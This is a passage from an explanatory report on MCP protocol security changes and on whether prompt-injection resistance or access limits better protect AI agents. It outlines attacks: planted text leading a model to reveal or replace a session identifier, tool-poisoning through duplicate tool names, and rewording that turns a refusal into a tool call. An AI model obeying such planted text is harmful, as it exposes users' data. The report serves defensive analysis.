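The July revision lets companies apply some of these restrictions at a gateway, software that all their requests pass through. According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a request sent over the internet must now carry the tool's name in a header, a labelled field outside the main message, so the gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the request. A server's developer can also have selected arguments copied into headers, so the gateway could check an email's recipient as well as the tool's name. The change does not cover local servers that exchange text with the host directly.

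The revision also tightens the login rules. A host must check which login service issued a response, and it may not use one service's credentials with another. The security company Akamai expects the changes to reduce attacks on authentication considerably, but warns that security in other areas now depends heavily on how well developers implement the protocol.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the protocol no longer has sessions that connect a user's requests. A server that keeps information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier for the basket to include in later calls. Because the identifier is in the model's context, planted text could lead the model to reveal it or replace it with another. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the user has permission to use the basket. If a server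 has no login, anyone with the identifier can use the basket, so the identifier should be hard to guess and expire after a limited time.

The revision also begins to retire Roots, a feature that lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. It will keep working for at least a year, but new software should not adopt it. Developers who want to limit folder access will have to use the server's settings or a sandbox.

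The remaining duties differ in strength:

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Check tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean outputs | Server's developer | Must |
| Distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server | Host's developer | Must |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Host's developer | Should |
| Show the inputs before making a call | Host's developer | Should |
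| Distinguish tools that have the same name on different servers | Host's developer | Should |

Most of the mandatory duties in the table fall on the server's developer, who may be the attacker in a tool-poisoning attack. The host's duties are mostly recommendations. The advice on human approval has the same wording in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol.

When two tools have the same name, the specification suggests putting a server identifier in front of the tool's name, which lets both load. This makes it harder for a malicious tool to replace a legitimate one, but it would remove the accidental protection that Pydantic AI gained by rejecting duplicates, because the poisoned description would reach the model under its longer name.

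### Better models or tighter limits

Shaikh and Montaruli found that Claude Fable 5 resisted almost every attack, while Amazon's Nova Pro resisted only about half. This gap is the best argument for relying on better models. No widely used framework made nearly as much difference without possibly blocking useful work. Restrictions also add delays and prevent legitimate actions, while a resistant model can read a stranger's message, ignore the attack in it and finish the task.

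In at least 68 trials with Fable 5, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these trials from the success rate. A company that buys access to a resistant model may therefore also be buying restrictions that work outside the model.

Their study also gives reasons not to rely on resistance alone. No model provider guarantees a particular level of resistance, and an update could change it without notice. Shaikh and Montaruli cite theoretical work concluding that agents may always be vulnerable to prompt injection. Radosevich and Halloran add that occasional refusals can create a false sense of security, because a small change in wording may turn a refusal into a tool call.

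A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all of Gray Swan's first coding attacks but very few of those from a stronger attacker. A limit on which folders the model can access doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion, although a bug or an overlooked way around it can still defeat it.

A simple calculation separates what training and restrictions each contribute:

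Expected loss = n × p × L

Here n is the number of attacks an agent encounters, p is the chance that each succeeds, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. If an agent encounters 100 attacks a year and p falls from 20% to 0.5%, the expected number of successes falls from 20 a year to one every two years. A company may reasonably accept that rate if each success exposes a draft memo, but it is still far too high if each success exposes the keys to every customer's data.

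Better training makes an attack less likely to succeed, while limiting an agent's folder access and credentials reduces the loss if it does. Checks on tool arguments can do either, depending on whether they stop the attack or only limit its effects. Better models therefore make some restrictions less necessary, particularly approval prompts for actions that are easy to undo. They do not justify giving an agent access it doesn't need, because removing that access has little downside and limits the loss even when an attacker finds wording that nobody has tested.
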